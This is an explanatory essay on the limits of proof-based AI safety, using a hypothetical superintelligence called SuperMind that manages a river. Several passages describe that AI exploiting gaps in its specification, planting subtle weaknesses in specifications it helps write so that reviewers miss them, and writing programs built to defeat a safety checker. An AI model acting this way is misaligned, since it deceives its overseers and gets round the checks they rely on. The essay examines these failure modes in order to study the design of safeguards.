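Even with a perfect model of the river, people still have to define harm. Suppose the specification requires at least 50 units of water an hour to reach the towns. SuperMind could run the water through the data centre first and return it at 40 degrees, which would meet the requirement but encourage bacteria. If engineers add a temperature limit, SuperMind may use a cleaning chemical that the specification doesn't mention. Each new rule closes one gap, but a system that searches for the cheapest permitted solution will tend to find the gaps that remain.

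*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that people can describe the conditions that are acceptable in one setting instead of defining harm in general. For a river, these might be a flow between 50 and 120 units, a temperature between 5 and 15 degrees, and no substance that is not already in the water. Such a list excludes many harms that the people writing it never imagined, as long as the instruments can detect the change. AI can help by inventing odd cases that satisfy a draft of the list, so that people notice what they forgot.

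But an AI that helps to write the specification can also shape it. SuperMind might express the towns' requirement as an average of 50 units an hour over the year. Six months at 100 and six months at zero would satisfy that clause, and a reviewer who reads hundreds like it could easily accept it. If reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of catching each planted weakness, independently of the others, and SuperMind plants ten, they will miss at least one about 65 per cent of the time. The response therefore opposes full automation and calls for narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who can still read and check the result.

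*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that worked on two libraries, one of which is part of Signal. CryptoProver received a fixed set of trusted mathematical facts and top-level contracts, which state what the main functions must do. It wrote the internal specifications and proofs itself, and the paper reports a full verification in 11.4 hours for about $467. A badly chosen internal specification does little damage here, because the proof still has to establish the top-level contract. The developers also added automatic checks against cheating, such as deleting a requirement or recovering an old proof from the project's history.

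The contracts are harder to check. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examines a coding agent's memory-safety proofs for a library that implements SHA-256, a standard method for computing digital fingerprints. All six proof files passed when the researchers rebuilt them from scratch. However, an audit found a counterexample in the error handling, so the proofs could not support a conclusion about the real library.

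CryptoProver's approach suits cryptography because experts largely agree on what the functions should compute, but there is no such agreement about everything SuperMind may do to a river. The towns would have to decide on the top-level contract themselves and keep it short enough to understand.

### Bugs in verified software

Verified systems have already failed because their assumptions were false. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers have to keep consistent records. Developers had proved all three correct, yet Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

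| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the system to networks and disks | 11 | a client could hide a second command inside a request |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | it did not ensure that the system would carry out each request only once |

One of the systems, Chapar, assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can deliver them twice, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. In a sluice controller, the same mistake might let a repeat of yesterday's command to open the gates undo today's command to close them. The proof would still be correct for a network that never repeats a message.

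The proofs did protect the parts they covered. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. The bugs they did find were in small components at the boundary, typically a few hundred lines long. A testing tool that concentrated on this boundary could detect 13 of the 16. The three systems were research prototypes, so the count is weak evidence of how often mature products fail.

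None of the problems found in the verified compiler CompCert were in its verified parts, according to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the machine instructions. The paper estimates that CompCert still has many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

Defenders can respond by extending the proof to cover more of the system, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did when they started theirs from the kernel's compiled bytes. Writing assumptions down also exposes mistakes in them. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety flaw, but the work uncovered incorrect safety comments and misleading documentation. These measures leave much less to defend, but a superintelligence would concentrate on what remains and might need to find only one mistake there.

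### Questions that no program can always answer

Verification also has a limit that better engineering cannot remove. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, in every case, whether another program has such a property. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) extends this result to AI agents that write and run code.

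A program of two lines shows the difficulty:

```
run program p
open the sluice gates fully
```

The gates open only if p eventually finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether such a program was dangerous could also tell whether any program p would finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every p.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) mentions a well-known application of these ideas, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). A perfect containment program would have to determine whether anything a superintelligence might run would harm people, and no program can do this in every case.

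An agent can also be built to defeat a particular checker:

```
if checker(this_program) == "safe":  divert the river
else:                                do nothing
```

The program diverts the river if the checker returns "safe" and does nothing if it returns "unsafe", so the checker is wrong either way. Franco and Gershenson also show that a list of approved tools does not solve the problem if it includes a general programming language. SuperMind can then write a forbidden program as data and have the approved tool run it.

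Real computers have limited memory and time, so a checker could in principle follow an agent until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, but this could take far too long. An agent whose memory holds ten entries, each with about 1,000 possible values, has about 10³⁰ possible states. At a billion states a second, a checker would need about 30 trillion years to examine them all. Franco and Gershenson prove that no method, even one that reads the agent's code, can be fast for every such agent, assuming a basic conjecture that most computer scientists believe.

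These results rule out a checker that quickly and correctly judges every program, but they allow one that approves some safe programs and rejects everything else, including the program built to defeat it. The gate that Omohundro defends works this way, blocking any action that comes without a proof.

Engineers can also design a system so that the unanswerable question no longer matters:

```
opening = min(request, 2)
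```

SuperMind may calculate its request with any program, and even if nobody can predict the result, the gates will never open by more than 2 metres.

### The cost of running only what is proved

A checker that never approves a dangerous agent will always reject some safe ones. To prove this, Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that does harmless work while it looks for evidence that the checker has approved it. If it finds any, it turns harmful. A checker that never approves a dangerous agent must therefore reject this one, which stays harmless because it is never approved.

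Nobody needs that agent, but people do need a lot of ordinary work that they may not manage to prove safe. Suppose an AI has 100 useful jobs a day, each worth 1 to its company, and the company can prove 70 of them safe. The other 30 would cost the company 5 and outsiders 60 in damage.

| Policy | Company gains | Outsiders lose | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only proved jobs | 70 | 0 | 70 |
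| Run every job | 95 | 60 | 35 |

A company that skips the check earns about 36 per cent more and can use the difference to undercut rivals that run it. This can happen without adverse selection, because customers who know which company runs the check may still not pay extra for safety that protects only outsiders.

Sharing the work would reduce the cost. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that people can reuse a world model and a specification with many AI systems. If a model of a river costs 10 million and 20 companies share it, each pays 500,000. But sharing won't help with a job that nobody knows how to specify. One commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover, and that question remains open.

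Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would accept the restriction for long. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks, so companies will want to use it directly. He also doesn't think AI will remain a tool that only answers questions, because somebody will ask it for the best next action, send the answer to a robot and repeat this in a loop.

Omohundro accepts that turning a tool into an agent is easy, and suspects that even models small enough to run on a phone may cause harm. Like ARIA, he would therefore protect the infrastructure that AI systems need to use, because a rival that leaves the gate out of its own software would still face one on the only sluice or inside every DNA synthesiser. This works much less well for activities that anyone can do on a private computer.

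### Safe, trusted and general AI

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. The result depends on unusual definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It counts as an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

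The proof uses a program that asks the system, A, about the program itself:

```
if A(this_program) == "always stops":  run for ever
else:                                  stop
```

Suppose A always answers eventually. If it answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever, so A has made a false claim. A safe A can therefore never give that answer, which means the program does stop. People who trust A can reach this conclusion by the same argument, but A can't state it without making it false. A human can solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI under the definition.

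Retraining system A to handle the puzzle would not help, because somebody could write a new puzzle about the retrained system. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network. They also relax the definition of safety to allow the system's stated probabilities to be off by up to 0.25. Even then, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but the system declines to answer whether it stops.

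The theorem is about whether a system's claims are true, so it does not show that a superintelligence must harm people. A system that makes only true claims could still drain a river. The theorem also does not show that humans reason better in general. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A second AI that trusted A could also solve A's puzzle, although it would have its own puzzle that it could not solve. For a gate, the theorem mostly restates the drawback of caution, since a gate can decline to approve an action without doing anything unsafe.

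### Ten permitted purchases

Each proof so far has concerned a single system. With several superintelligences, the combined result can be disastrous even if every action is safe by itself.

Suppose a region has 1,000 tonnes of chlorine a year, and the towns' waterworks need 300 to disinfect the drinking water. To prevent hoarding, the law bars any firm from buying more than a tenth of the supply. Alice's company wants 100 tonnes for its cooling system. SuperMind proves that the order stays within the limit and that 900 tonnes will remain, three times what the waterworks need. Nine other firms submit the same proof about their own orders. Together the ten firms buy all 1,000 tonnes and the waterworks get nothing, even though no firm has broken a rule, lied or colluded.

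Each proof describes a world in which nobody else buys chlorine. If xᵢ is the amount that firm i buys, the gates checked that every xᵢ was at most 100. To protect the waterworks, they should have checked that

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ ≤ 700.

The simplest fix is to lower the limit to 70 tonnes per firm. Each firm can then prove its own order safe without knowing anything about the others, because ten orders of 70 cannot exceed 700. But if only three firms want chlorine, they can buy only 210 tonnes between them, and 490 go unused. The limit also fails if an eleventh firm enters the market, or if one owner secretly controls several firms.

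A shared record of purchases wastes less. If the firms have already bought S tonnes, the gate accepts an order for x only when S + x ≤ 700. The gate has to handle one order at a time, as SuperMind's purchasing gate does. The record must also include purchases from other markets and orders that suppliers have accepted but not yet delivered. If the supply can fall during the year, the proof also needs a lower bound on it.

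No firm can prove what nine superintelligences will decide to do tomorrow. It can rely only on a limit enforced by something else, such as a gate at every chlorine supplier. The joint proof then depends on every supplier using the gate. If one supplier doesn't, the total could be wrong even though each firm's proof is still valid.

A single exchange that handled all the chlorine could keep the record, as could a public agency that collected reports from several exchanges. Either would learn a great deal about each firm's plans and could favour some firms. Publishing every order would also help the AIs to collude, just as pricing agents colluded when they could see their rivals' past prices. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points to zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody prove a statement about private records without revealing them. The firms could perhaps use these to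 show that their orders totalled less than 700 while keeping each order secret.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. For example, one firm may know the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, and another may own a machine that can make the virus. Neither can produce it without the other. Checking only what each capability leads to by itself will miss this danger.

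Nobody could check every combination of actions for danger. With 1,000 permitted types of action, there are about 166 million possible sets of three and more than 10²³ sets of ten. *Bounded Agents* describes a shortcut. If every way of causing a certain harm requires the same two actions, blocking that pair prevents the harm. This also blocks harmless uses of the pair, and people still need to know every route to the harm. The paper's record of actions covers only one session, so if ten firms each carried out part of a harmful combination in separate sessions, each would appear harmless.

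Limits on political influence are even harder to specify. Suppose ten firms each buy a tenth of the region's newspapers, and every AI editor independently decides that stories about the river are bad for business. A register could show who owns each paper, and a proof could confirm that nobody owns more than a tenth. But there is no figure like the waterworks' 300 tonnes for how much independent reporting voters need to stay in control.

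### Which harms a proof can cover

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and where small disturbances do not quickly grow into large ones, such as power grids and supply chains. In general, a proof covers a harm better when a computer controls the step that causes it, and less well when the harm depends on how living things or people respond. The table runs from the harms that proof covers best to those it covers worst:

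| Harm | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a computer | only programs with permission can read or change the data | stolen permissions, tampering with the machine, operators whom an AI has persuaded |
| Synthesis of unapproved DNA | the machine makes only sequences on the approved list | mistakes in the list, machines without the check |
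| Damage to a water supply or power grid | levels stay within limits under every condition in the model | faulty sensors, effects missing from the model |
| Exhaustion of a shared supply | total purchases stay below a limit | purchases outside the record, hidden owners, substitutes that also run short |
| Release of a new disease | a sequence fails to meet certain known conditions for infection | unknown biological effects, other kinds of harm |
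| Manipulation of one person | the AI sends no more than a fixed amount of information | what the message leads the person to believe or do |
| Slow political influence | spending and ownership stay within legal limits | whether people can still form their own views and change the government's course |
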